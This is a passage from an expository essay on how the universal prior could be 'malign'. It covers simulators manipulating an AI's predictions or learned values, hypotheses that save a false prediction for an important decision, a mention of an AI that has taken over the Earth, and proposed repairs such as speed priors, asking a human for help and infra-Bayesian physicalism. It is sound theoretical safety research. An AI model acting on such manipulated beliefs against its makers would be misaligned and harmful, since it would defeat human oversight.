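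Simulators who control a large world can raise the stakes inside a simulation. Suppose they promise resources outside the simulation, worth 100,000, to each simulated civilisation that yields, and the user believes them. Yielding is now worth 0.99 × 100,000 = 99,000, while fighting is still worth 10,000. She therefore yields, and loses 1,000,000 if she is in the real world.

Any payment above about 10,101 is enough to change her mind, because the 99 simulated civilisations together then receive more than the 1,000,000 that the real one gives up. The simulators therefore have to give at least as much as they take, measured by the user's own values. They may still make the offer if they value her territory more than she does. Matolcsi regards such an offer as a fair deal and thinks people should let it influence them. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024),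 he considers how people could use similar offers to persuade an AI that has taken over the Earth to spare humanity. He traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007.

The deal is fair only if the user's probabilities are right. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* points out that simulators with a more accurate prior could exploit a user whose prior gives their world too much weight. If her prior overstates the odds of being in their simulations by 10 bits, she overvalues their payments by a factor of about 1,000, and the simulators could buy territory worth 1,000,000 for about 1,000. Stake weighting doesn't correct this, because it multiplies the stakes by the same faulty probabilities.

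Matolcsi grants that some simulators could offer very large rewards, but thinks this changes little, because the user might also be in a world as large as theirs. If she gives that a probability of one in a million, and fighting would be worth 10^12 there, it adds 1,000,000 to the expected value of fighting, which outweighs the promise of 100,000. But her decision now depends on a guess about the largest worlds she can imagine, and the simulators could respond by promising more.

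Another commenter compares this to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens astronomical harm if you refuse. Anyone who multiplies small probabilities by unlimited stakes seems bound to pay. The commenter thinks the decision-maker should refuse, since the threats cancel out when nobody knows what the simulators want. Matolcsi replies that she can predict that almost all simulators would want her to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators value and then serves them. If he is right, not knowing their particular aims isn't enough to make the threats cancel out.

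### Refusing in advance

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses a policy before learning her situation. She picks the one with the highest expected value under her prior and follows it whatever she then observes. In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025), Wyeth describes this as keeping every commitment the agent would have wanted to make beforehand.

In his example, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega offers you 10 dollars. If it lands heads, you get 1,000 dollars, but only if you would have turned down the 10 dollars on tails. A policy of taking the 10 dollars earns 5 dollars on average, and a policy of refusing earns 500. Someone who has already seen tails would do better to take the money, but a UDT agent refuses it.

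A participant in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggests treating simulators in the same way. They simulate the user only because they expect to influence her, so if they can predict that her policy is to ignore what they want, they have no reason to run the simulation. In the oracle example, simulators run 99 simulations for each real crisis if the civilisation would yield, and none if it would fight regardless. The 0.99 probability of being in a simulation therefore depends on the civilisation's policy, and a civilisation that would fight regardless can be confident that it is in the real world.

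This works best if the user can tell which forecasts the simulators have influenced. Otherwise, she may have to give up honest forecasts too. In the earlier game with invented payoffs, she gained nothing on average because she and the simulators chose independently. Suppose instead that they can predict her policy, and she commits to relying on the prior 9 per cent of the time. Interfering is then worth 0.09 × 10 − 1 = −0.1 to them, so they leave the prior alone. She gains 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 on average, far below the 5 she would gain if she could always rely on an honest prior.

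The simulators might also commit first, for instance to simulating and punishing users whether or not this ever works. Refusing would then no longer prevent the simulations. A participant in *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* doubts that updateless agents would reliably avoid such races to commit first.

A more conventional decision rule doesn't avoid the problem. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what her action will cause. Wyeth says in the 2025 discussion that such an agent would make concessions only to a universe she believes she is in. Someone replies that the simulators need only that belief. If she concludes that 99.9 per cent of her copies are in simulations that reward obedience, she will think that obeying will probably bring a reward, so causal decision theory recommends it.

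### Whether a decision rule can correct a belief

The main objection in the same discussion is that every decision rule needs a description of the situation, and the prior supplies it. "You need beliefs in order to choose actions", one participant writes. To the user, malign hypotheses are just beliefs about the world. If she decides that some of her beliefs are malign, that is another belief from the same prior.

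The defender of the updateless reply tries to state it more precisely. Simulators are malign for a user if, given everything she has observed, the world in which they simulate her is more probable than the real world. If her decision takes no account of their simulation, they have no motive to run it, so the probability of their world falls to zero and the real world becomes more probable.

The critic asks what it means to disregard the simulation, since an agent cannot ignore what her own model of the world predicts. The defender relies on a logical counterfactual, which describes what would follow if a fact about the agent's reasoning were different. The critic cannot tell which fact is supposed to change, and the defender admits that nobody has a formal theory of such counterfactuals.

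The critic's best example doesn't mention simulators. An agent's model of the world, which she cannot inspect, suddenly predicts that most of her actions will have terrible results. She doesn't know that anyone is threatening her, so she has no threat to refuse. The manipulating programs in the earlier device example worked the same way, since the user saw only a high probability that the device was safe.

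Updateless refusal is therefore a plausible answer to simulators whom the user can identify and whose motives she understands. Matolcsi's oracle could have refused in this way, because it described the whole scheme before it gave in. But updateless refusal doesn't help a user who receives only the combined forecast of many programs, unless she can find out why they predict what they do.

### Payments to worlds that do not exist

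Adopting UDT with the universal prior also creates a new problem for the user. Wyeth argues in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* that she may have to make sacrifices to benefit universes she already knows are not hers. He therefore calls UDT "malign in about the same sense as the Solomonoff prior".

In an example from Demski's essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Omega tosses a coin once. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars every week forever. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent 10,000 dollars for every week in which she would have paid after tails. The coin lands tails. A UDT agent keeps paying because, under the original even odds, paying has an expected value of 4,950 dollars a week. After 100 weeks she has paid 10,000 dollars, even though she knew before the first payment that the coin had landed tails.

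Demski then imagines Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward people for following a policy that ignores bargains like Omega's. If the prior gives this world enough weight, a UDT agent on Earth will refuse to pay Omega even once. Suppose the prior gives Lizard World a probability of 1 per cent, and the reward there is a million dollars. Refusing then has an expected value of 10,000 dollars, while paying Omega once on Earth has an expected value of about 4,900. The agent therefore refuses, even though she can see that she is on Earth. The universal prior includes a vast number of such strange worlds, and Demski concludes that a UDT agent who starts with it will probably never learn to act sensibly.

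A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objects that agents who update can have the same trouble. Someone might be sure from the start that God will reward her after death for never eating apples. Nothing she observes in her lifetime will refute this, so the fault seems to be in her prior and not in UDT. The objection is right about hypotheses that agree with everything she sees. But unlike a UDT agent, an agent who updates can stop obeying Lizard World when she finds herself on Earth. Wyeth's earlier reassurance that manipulating programs lose weight as their predictions fail also doesn't apply to a UDT agent, because she keeps choosing by the weights she started with.

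Wyeth and Demski both recommend a compromise. Wyeth would have an agent update at least until it knows as much as its builders. He advises a person who wants to adopt UDT to start from her recent beliefs, perhaps everything she knows now. Demski considers an agent that updates on each observation after a delay. If the delay were a year, the agent would pay Omega for a year and then stop, because by then it would have updated on the coin landing tails. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent could keep paying for each new toss.

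An imaginary critic in Demski's essay replies that such an agent would want to rewrite herself to become fully updateless, because this looks better from her present point of view. Demski answers that he knows of no proof that a UDT agent wouldn't also rewrite herself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results about when agents keep their decision rules, for several versions of UDT. The critic's position may therefore be somewhat stronger now.

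Neither compromise removes Christiano's simulators. Updating on the agent's observations rules out Lizard World but leaves the simulators' programs in place, because the simulators reproduce those observations exactly.

### When the agent has to learn what to value

So far we have assumed that the user knows what she values. An AI system may have to learn this from data. In the 2016 exchange, the reader who imagined Mu argued that Mu would attack the learning process. One such process is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they behave. Mu could simulate many copies of the system together with "mumans", creatures who look and act like humans but ultimately want what Mu wants. The system might then conclude that its makers are probably mumans.

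Stake weighting doesn't help here because the stakes are the same on both sides, so the choice depends only on the probabilities. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.99 to its makers being mumans and 0.01 to their being human. It follows the advice to act as if it were in the real world, where it controls territory worth 1,000,000 to whichever set of values it serves. Serving human values then has an expected value of 10,000, compared with 990,000 for serving Mu's.

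Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes the same weakness in any system whose goals refer to the causes of its data. For example, a system might aim to do what its programmers really want, and identify the programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. Simulators who change the most probable cause of the keystrokes also change the goal. Yudkowsky suggests giving people a direct check, such as a switch, that works whatever the system believes about its surroundings.

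Ignoring Mu would protect a system in the real world, because Mu can tamper only with the copies in its own simulations. But the designers would again have to define which hypotheses to ignore. A comment on Matolcsi's post proposes an oracle that aims to give accurate answers to its makers in the real world and is indifferent to how well it does in simulations. This would work if the designers could specify which world is real, but they face the same difficulty, because a perfect simulation contains makers who fit the same description as the real ones.

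Yudkowsky would prefer that an AI system not think about distant superintelligences, since their scheme depends on the system trying to model them. Christiano replies in a comment on the Arbital article that it is futile to keep a sophisticated system from considering something that people can imagine. He is more hopeful that the system can learn from its mistakes. If it has wrongly predicted a hundred times that it was in a simulation, it should learn the general principle that it isn't in one. He also notes that AIXI considers simple predictors that reject the simulation argument, which limits how confident AIXI can become in that argument.

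Yudkowsky doubts that a system that believes it is in a simulation must be wrong. If the simulators run a million copies of the system, most systems in its position are in simulations, and a method that removes only false beliefs will not remove this one. Learning from a hundred failures also requires a hundred opportunities to fail safely, whereas the simulators in Christiano's original argument save their false prediction for an important decision. Christiano accepts that even a few mistakes could be dangerous, because the same mistake could occur in every prediction system at once and persist until a person corrected it. He therefore thinks designers would have to ensure that a few errors could not do serious damage, which he calls a very hard constraint.

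## Priors and learning rules altered to resist manipulation

A better decision rule cannot correct the probabilities it starts from, so several researchers have tried to repair the prior or the way the user learns from it. The repairs below all keep a very broad range of hypotheses.

### Charging programs for their running time

The universal prior ignores running time, so a short program can simulate a world for billions of years without losing any weight. In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which gives low probability to data that take a long time to compute. His definition uses a procedure called FAST. In phase i, FAST runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 5-bit program gets 32 steps and a 9-bit program gets two. A program that first prints the data in a later phase adds less to their probability.

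Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that Schmidhuber's prior is, up to a constant factor,

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x),

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. They also propose a variant that treats length as the universal prior does:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

In the variant, doubling a program's running time halves its weight, just as adding one bit to its length does. Suppose that in the earlier example with the data 0101, the 5-bit program takes 160 steps and the 9-bit program takes 10. Both then have a weight of 1/5,120, so the shorter program loses its sixteen-to-one advantage.

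Manipulating programs are especially slow because they run one world inside another. Suppose a manipulating program is 690 bits long and takes 2^100 steps, while an honest program is 700 bits long and takes 2^80 steps. The universal prior favours the manipulating program by 10 bits. The variant adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the length, which gives totals of 790 bits for the manipulating program and 780 for the honest one, so it favours the honest program by 10 bits. Schmidhuber's own prior counts each bit of length twice, so the two programs tie at 1,480.

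The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time. It would cancel the 30 to 40 bits that Xu guessed the manipulating program saves only if that program ran about a billion to a trillion times as long as the honest one. That is possible, but an honest program that simulates the whole universe is also extremely slow.

The penalty for a slow start also shrinks as the data grow. Suppose the simulators need 2^100 steps to prepare and then write symbols as fast as an honest program does, at 2^20 steps each. At the first symbol, their time penalty is about 80 bits larger than the honest program's. After 2^30 symbols, the honest program has used 2^50 steps, and the difference has fallen to about 50 bits. Filan and colleagues prove that slow programs eventually contribute almost nothing, but only if their running time grows faster than that of some other program for the same data. One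 long delay at the start doesn't meet this condition.

### What speed priors can predict

A user of the variant still predicts well when a reasonably fast program could estimate the probabilities of her data. Here "reasonably fast" means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. If an informed forecaster would lose L in total over n predictions, Filan and colleagues show that the user's expected extra loss is at most

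2D + 2√(L D),

where D grows in proportion to log n. On a sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, the number of errors therefore grows at most logarithmically. The corresponding limit for the universal prior doesn't grow at all. For Schmidhuber's prior, Filan and colleagues prove the logarithmic limit only for sequences without randomness, and they suspect that it fails for random ones.

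Unlike the universal prior, both speed priors can be computed to any desired accuracy, but the known methods take time that grows exponentially with the length n of the data for Schmidhuber's prior, and doubly exponentially (roughly as 2 to the power of 2^n) for the variant. No method can compute either in polynomial time. The proof adapts Putnam's argument. If a polynomial-time method computed the prior, we could use it to construct a sequence that it predicts badly, but that sequence would be quick to print, so the prior would have to predict it well.

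Because the variant is computable, the simulators could now calculate the user's forecasts exactly. But the variant would penalize their program for the time this took. With the known method for computing the variant, the penalty in bits could itself grow exponentially with the length of the data. The simulators would probably have to estimate her forecasts by quicker reasoning.

### Fast programs that contain slow ones

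Penalising slow programs may also fail to keep out agents with their own goals. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarises an argument by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, that even a very fast program can contain a part that wastes time. For example, a fast way to classify pictures may be to search for a neural network that can do it, then run that network. Finding a faster network would take a longer search, so the whole program may finish sooner with a slower one.

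Suppose that 1,000 steps of search find a network that needs 50 steps per picture, and that 5,000 steps find one that needs 10. For 50 pictures, the first method takes 3,500 steps and the second takes 5,500. The speed prior therefore favours the first method, whose network has 40 unnecessary steps per picture and might use them to pursue some goal other than classifying pictures. With more than 100 pictures, the longer search takes fewer steps in total, so Hubinger's argument is weaker for a network that the program uses many times. The argument also shows only that there is room for misdirected computation, not how likely it is.

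Xu adds that a world whose inhabitants evolve and think very quickly might still dominate a speed prior.

### Leaving out slow programs altogether

A stricter repair sets fixed limits on length, running time and memory. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, gives equal weight to all programs of exactly T bits and runs them on a machine that stops after t steps or when it needs more than s cells of memory. Short programs still get more weight, because many T-bit strings begin with the same short program and the machine ignores the remaining bits. If T is 20, for example, 1/32 of the strings (32,768 of 1,048,576) begin with any given 5-bit program.

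The resulting forecaster is computable, and its expected total log loss exceeds that of any program within the time and memory limits by at most the program's length in bits. If a 1,000-bit program can forecast the weather within those limits, the user's expected loss is at most 1,000 bits more than the program's, however long she continues. This regret bound doesn't depend on how the situations she faces are selected, so it still holds if they change. Moving to another universal machine adds the length of a translation program to the bound, provided that the new machine allows somewhat more time and memory.

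The weakness is that every allowed program may forecast poorly. If the best one loses an average of 0.01 bits more per forecast than someone who knows the true probabilities, it falls 10,000 bits behind over a million forecasts, and the bound allows the user to fall just as far behind. Bushnaq notes that people often forecast quite well with the computing power they have, but he doesn't know why.

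Simulators whose world takes more than t steps to produce the data now have zero weight. But a commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* points out that a realistic time limit would also exclude our own universe, because it is an extremely inefficient way to compute anything. The surviving programs would be whatever shortcuts happened to predict the data. The commenter thinks one of them might be an efficient learning method with a prior and goals of its own.

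The defender of cut-off induction replies that scientists also use approximations and rarely simulate anything from fundamental laws. The critic answers that scientists judge a theory by its own simplicity and ignore the complexity of the approximations they use to work out its consequences. The distinction matters when the user faces a new kind of decision, because a shortcut that worked on her past data may not describe the world that produced them.

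The defender also doubts that a general learner would have much weight, since a learner that runs a second program is nearly always longer than the second program alone. The critic replies that even a moderately complicated world can take more bits to describe than many learners do. The critic seems to be right, because a learner doesn't have to contain a description of the world at the start. If the description takes 10,000 bits and the learner 2,000, the learner starts with an 8,000-bit advantage and can get the missing information from the data.

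The defender then appeals to the limit on regret. As with the universal prior, the limit doesn't stop a program with goals from saving its false prediction for an important decision. The critic offered about $400 for an explanation of how the limit could rule out such programs.

Cut-off induction might nevertheless resemble methods that people already use. *Proof idea* sketches an argument that training a neural network approximates it. Bushnaq later proved a similar limit for Bayesian learning on networks, which depends on the fraction of possible network settings that behave almost identically instead of on program length. If one setting in 2^1,000 behaves like a good forecaster, the limit is about 1,000 bits. Bushnaq doubts that every network design weights hypotheses as a computer's programs do. A commenter on *Proof idea* objects that program length affects such results only if someone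 builds it into the prior.

### Hiding the choice of universal machine

The user could make her prior hard for the simulators to predict, rather than exclude them. Xu suggests using very precise historical data to choose the universal machine. For example, the user could base the choice on the exact arrival times of a million raindrops. Simulators would have to reproduce that history in detail to find out which machine she used.

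If simulators cannot tell which users have machines that suit them, they lose the 20 to 30 bits that Xu guessed they could save by targeting those users, and keep only the 10 bits or so they save by concentrating on important decisions. However, the user gives up control over her machine. A careless draw could even give her a dogmatic prior, so she would need to draw from a pool of machines that were all acceptable.

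The repair works only if simulating precise histories takes a lot of computation, and Xu warns that in some worlds it may not. Another problem arises if the user's data include the raindrop record. A manipulating program has to reproduce all her data to survive, so simulators who have done this already know which machine she chose. Her choice then stays secret only from simulators who plan in general terms. Running her history in full still takes more computation, because simulators may have to run a million to a billion histories to find one user with a suitable machine. Xu also mentions that different civilisations might coordinate without communicating, each serving the users whose machines happened to suit it.

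### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

Simulators do harm when the user acts on their false prediction. She could avoid this by acting only when all her leading hypotheses agree, and asking someone when they disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda turn this idea into an algorithm in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), for a system that learns to imitate a particular person, the demonstrator. Its hypotheses are models of the demonstrator, such as programs weighted by length. The algorithm is computable if the programs must also run in linear time, meaning that the number of steps is proportional to the length of the history.

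At each step, the imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model in its leading set if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number fixed in advance. For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and takes the action with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. It updates its weights only on the demonstrator's choices.

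Suppose there are two leading models and two possible actions, stopping and going on. The honest model gives stopping a probability of 0.9 and going on a probability of 0.1, while the manipulating model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The imitator stops with probability 0.2, goes on with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.7. The models' relative weights don't affect these probabilities, as long as both models are in the leading set.

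If the true model is in that set, the probability that the imitator chooses an action without asking is never higher than the demonstrator's probability of choosing it. In the example, the total chance of going on is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.17, where the second term covers the cases in which the imitator asks and the demonstrator decides to go on. At any one step, an action can be at most twice as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge.

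Over many steps these increases could multiply, so the imitator also has to ask less and less often. Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step, A the number of possible actions, and w the prior weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that

E[Σ θ³] ≤ A α^(−3) (24/w + 12),

where the sum covers the imitator's whole life. The sum is finite, so θ must approach zero. They also show that the true model stays in the leading set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. From these results they derive a limit on the probability of any event, such as a disaster. If the event would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator, although the limit falls very slowly as the event becomes less likely. This last result requires that an action have the same effect whoever chooses it.

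To test the algorithm, Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million models of her, and α was 10^(−14). In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. That is far below the formula's upper limit on the sum, about 2 × 10^50, which the imitator wouldn't exceed even by asking at every step. But the test didn't include any models designed to exploit the algorithm.

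### What asking for help requires

α determines how far the true model can fall behind simulators before the imitator ignores it. If the manipulating models lead by 40 bits, α has to be below 2^(−40), about one in a trillion, and the factor α^(−3) in the bound then exceeds 10^36. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, which the designers have to estimate. With α set that way, the bound for a true model of 1,000 bits would exceed 2^4,000.

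Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness, and suggest reducing it by having the demonstrator make all the choices for an initial period. This helps if most wrong models soon make mistakes, but hardly at all in their extreme case, where each wrong model differs from the true one at only one moment, and that moment is different for each model. Manipulative programs that wait for an important decision would behave much the same way.

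The guarantee also assumes realizability, meaning that one of the models must be exactly right about the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, but it may be easier to satisfy than the same assumption about the world. Kosoy points out that, with enough computing power, a learner's hypotheses could include a human mind long before they included everything outside it. The drawback is that an imitator offers the judgment of the person it imitates, whereas someone might have wanted the universal prior to forecast things that no person could.

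A forecaster could use the same rule, but would need somebody who knew the answer. A review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that enough data should remove malign programs, but a commenter objects that the user never gets feedback on some important decisions. The reviewer accepts this, but thinks feedback during use isn't essential. If the designers can tell which answer is right in every class of problem a malign program could recognise, they can include such problems in the training data.

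The commenter answers that they would also have to find those problems in advance. Otherwise the system might first encounter one in use, and its first mistake could be catastrophic. Asking for help reduces this danger when an expert is available and the decision can wait. It doesn't help the group that wants to know today what someone in a sealed room will conclude after a year.

### Hypotheses about the world instead of the user's data

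Kosoy blames the Cartesian standpoint for much of the exposure to manipulation. She and Alexander Appel have developed an alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she explained to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. A Cartesian agent's hypotheses need bridge rules, which translate the state of the physical world into the agent's observations. These rules serve the same function as the output rule in a program, and they can be far more complicated than the laws of physics.

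Kosoy illustrates the problem with an example in which someone throws a towel over an AI system's camera, turning every pixel black. The system could consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature changes. A physicist would dismiss this because the laws of physics don't depend on that camera. But "all the pixels are black" is a very short description of the system's own data, so the hypothesis is only a few bits longer than ordinary physics. A Cartesian agent also cannot consider what happened before it existed, since its hypotheses are only about its own experience.

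In Kosoy's theory, a hypothesis describes the world from no particular point of view. The agent knows its own program and searches the hypothetical world for places where that program is running. The hypothesis predicts that the agent will observe the inputs the program receives there. If the program never runs in some world, the agent can more or less ignore that world.

This removes the part of the description that points to the user. In the earlier example based on Wei Dai's reply, the honest program was 700 bits long and the manipulating program was 690. The difference came entirely from their pointers, which took up 250 and 240 bits. Without the pointers, both programs are 450 bits long, and the manipulating program loses its advantage.

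### Sets of probabilities

Another problem is that an agent inside the world is too small to contain an exact model of everything around it. The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory is meant to deal with this failure of realizability by letting a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent calculates each policy's lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set, and chooses the policy for which this minimum is highest.

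In Kosoy's example, the even-numbered bits of a sequence follow a rule that the agent can learn, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule it has considered. An ordinary Bayesian might treat the odd bits as tosses of a fair coin. If they are mostly 1s, a hypothesis that is wrong about the even bits but predicts many 1s can gain weight, and the agent may never learn the rule for the even bits. With a set of distributions, the agent can hold a definite hypothesis about the even bits without committing to one about the odd bits.

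Suppose a ticket pays 10 if the next odd bit is 1, and the set allows any probability from 0.2 to 0.9. The agent values the ticket at 2 and would rather have a certain payment of 4. Someone who averaged the two extremes would value it at 5.5 and take the ticket. The agent's caution guarantees that its expected utility is at least the minimum it calculated, as long as the true distribution is in the set. But it also makes the agent turn down many bets that would have been good.

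### Whether physicalism is enough

In a discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy says that malign hypotheses lose their astronomical advantage under her theory, which would make it practical to ask for help when hypotheses disagree. She doesn't claim that the theory eliminates malign hypotheses. The commenter who thought such methods would fail beyond a gap of about 30 bits doubts that the remaining gap would be small enough. Kosoy asks what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true hypothesis doesn't.

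One possible answer is that the simulation hypothesis doesn't need to explain more if the simulators' world has simpler laws. Suppose their laws take 20 fewer bits to specify than ours. Their world still contains a place where the agent's program runs and receives the right inputs, so it fits the evidence and has about a million times the weight of ours. Removing the pointers doesn't change this difference.

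The commenter thinks that any solution must come from decision theory, with an agent that judges policies by their effects on everything it values, as in stake weighting. Kosoy answers that her theory already does something like this, because it has no subjective expectations and evaluates policies without updating. She describes it as a formal version of UDT with some additions. If so, her theory also needs an answer to Demski's worry about Lizard World, where a UDT agent obeys the rules of a world it can see it isn't in.

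Another commenter questions whether designers could put the theory into practice, arguing that people don't seem to be born with a particular set of bridge rules and acquire any such rules through learning. The commenter expects the same of advanced AI systems, and expects that programmers wouldn't control the systems' hypotheses in such detail. Kosoy replies that programmers do have control, because the specific code they write works well for some hypotheses and badly for others.

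She is less confident about letting a Cartesian system learn physicalism from a reasoner inside one of its hypotheses, because that reasoner could have its own goals. She suspects, but had not proved at the time of writing, that two agents designed as physicalists from the start would come to agree about the world they share, so that an AI system and its user couldn't reach opposite conclusions about whether they are in a simulation.

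## Acting without a universal prior

A decision-maker could do without the universal prior instead of repairing it. She could start from a short list of possibilities, follow whichever adviser has the best record, use a learning rule that a computer can run, or defer to people who will correct her.

### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage gave expected-utility theory its best-known axioms in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). They imply that someone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if she had probabilities and maximised expected utility. They don't determine which probabilities she should start with, so her prior is subjective.

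Savage did not mean this theory for every decision. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by his son, quotes him summing up his approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and the opposing one with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." *Making decisions in large worlds* uses the proverbs to distinguish small worlds, where the decision-maker can always look before she leaps, from large worlds, where she cannot cross some bridges until she comes to them. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, notes that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world.

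*Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* compares two design problems. A manufacturer who wants to pack 12 ounces of soup in as little tin as possible can use geometry to find the best dimensions. (For a given volume, a closed cylinder needs the least metal when its height equals its diameter.) An aircraft manufacturer designing a flight control system cannot list all the conditions the aircraft will meet, so nobody can prove that a design is the best.

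The same problem can be small for one person and large for another. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) models the decision-maker as a simple machine and compares the complexity of her problem, N, with her cognitive ability, M. When N/M is small, she almost always makes the same guess as a Bayesian. When N/M is large, even her best way of learning leaves her ignorant in ways that resemble people's rules of thumb.

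In a small world, a subjective prior has the same kind of guarantee as the universal prior. If the user gives equal weight to eight hypotheses, her total log loss exceeds that of the best one by at most three bits, though all eight may predict poorly. *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) describes a subjective Bayesian whose estimate varies slightly less than a simple average of the observations but becomes badly biased if two quantities that her prior treats as unrelated are moderately correlated. The paper also argues that Savage's axioms don't show that the prior expresses what she believes about the world.

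A decision-maker can replace a model that fails. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) proposes that she enlarge her model as she deliberates, and accept that a new consideration may reverse her choice. Savage avoided such reversals by assuming an ideal model that already takes every consideration into account implicitly. *The Bounded Bayesian* (2013) describes a supervising process that builds and revises small models, and gives conditions under which their probabilities converge to those of a larger model. It also asks what justifies decision theory in a small world if the usual justifications assume coherent beliefs about the whole world.

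The main gap in this approach is that a small model may fail without warning. The scientist who treated 010101… as coin tosses could notice after 20 symbols that they alternated perfectly, which has a probability of about one in 524,000 for a fair coin. She could then add a hypothesis about alternation. But if the first sign that her model is wrong is a disaster, she will revise it too late to prevent the harm.

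### Following the best expert

Another way to act is to collect advisers, called experts, and rely more on those who do well. They can be people, statistical models or simple rules. The exponential-weights algorithm works as follows, where η is a small positive number fixed in advance:

1. Give each expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an expert at random, with probability proportional to weight, and follow that expert's advice.
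3. Find out what each expert's advice would have cost, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × cost), then start the next round.

Suppose there are N experts and T rounds. If the user picks the best value of η, her expected total loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most

√((T/2) ln N).

For 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 118, or 0.012 a round. With a million experts, it rises only to about 263. The limit holds for any sequence of losses, as long as whoever sets them cannot foresee the decision-maker's random picks.

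The proof follows the total weight of all the experts, which starts at N. If the user's expected loss in a round is ℓ, the total is multiplied by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) in that round, by a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. After T rounds, with a total expected loss of L, it is at most N e^(−ηL + η²T/8). But it cannot be less than the weight of the best expert alone, which is e^(−ηB) if that expert has lost B. Comparing the two gives

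L − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is large when η is small, because the user is slow to find the best expert, and the second is large when η is large, because she reacts too strongly to luck. In the example the best η is about 0.047, which makes each term about 59.

This guarantee doesn't assume realizability. Even if every expert is wrong about the world, the user will do nearly as well as the best of them. That can still mean doing badly, because if the best expert loses 0.4 a round, the user may lose 0.41.

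### When advice changes the future

Regret compares the user's losses with the losses that following an expert's advice would have produced in the same rounds. If her actions affect later rounds, following that expert from the start might have led to different rounds.

Suppose that in the first round she can sign a contract that makes her lose 1 in every later round, whatever she does. One expert advises her not to sign, and without the contract she would never lose anything by following that expert. If she signs, she loses 1 per round whichever expert she follows, so her measured regret stops growing. After 10,000 rounds her regret is at most 1, so the guarantee holds, but it leaves out the loss of at least 9,999 that signing caused.

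*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a case in which minimising regret also minimises reward. Somebody predicts the decision-maker's choice, and the rewards depend on p, the probability that she chooses option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more than that. If she is certain to choose option 1, she gets 3/4. Option 2 would have paid 1, so her regret is 1/4. If she is certain to choose option 2, both options pay 1/4, so her regret is zero but she gets only a third of the reward she would get by choosing option 1 with certainty.

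Decision theorists disagree about the rational choice in problems of this kind, as Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge. The contract doesn't depend on that dispute, and it more closely resembles the decisions for which people might want a universal prior.

### Prices that no trader can exploit

The third approach keeps a very broad range of hypotheses but replaces Bayes's rule with a method a computer can carry out. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) set out to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Ordinary probability theory cannot do this, because it requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from what she knows. Someone who is certain of the definition of π would have to be certain of its 87,653rd digit, even if she had never calculated it.

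Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A trader is a program that buys and sells shares each day based on the prices. It exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A logical inductor is any sequence of daily prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

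Many good habits of reasoning follow from this one condition. The price of every statement must settle down, because if it kept moving below 40 cents and then above 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents each time. If exactly one of three statements must be true, their prices must approach a total of one dollar. If the total were 90 cents, a trader could buy one share of each and gain 10 cents without knowing which statement was true.

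To compute such prices, Garrabrant and colleagues list all the polynomial-time traders and combine them into one firm. A copy of the k-th trader with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), so the firm can never lose more than two dollars. Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm could gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because traders may only change their orders gradually as prices change. Without this rule, the statement "this statement's price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since traders would buy it below 50 cents and sell it at any other price.

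### Dominating the universal prior in the limit

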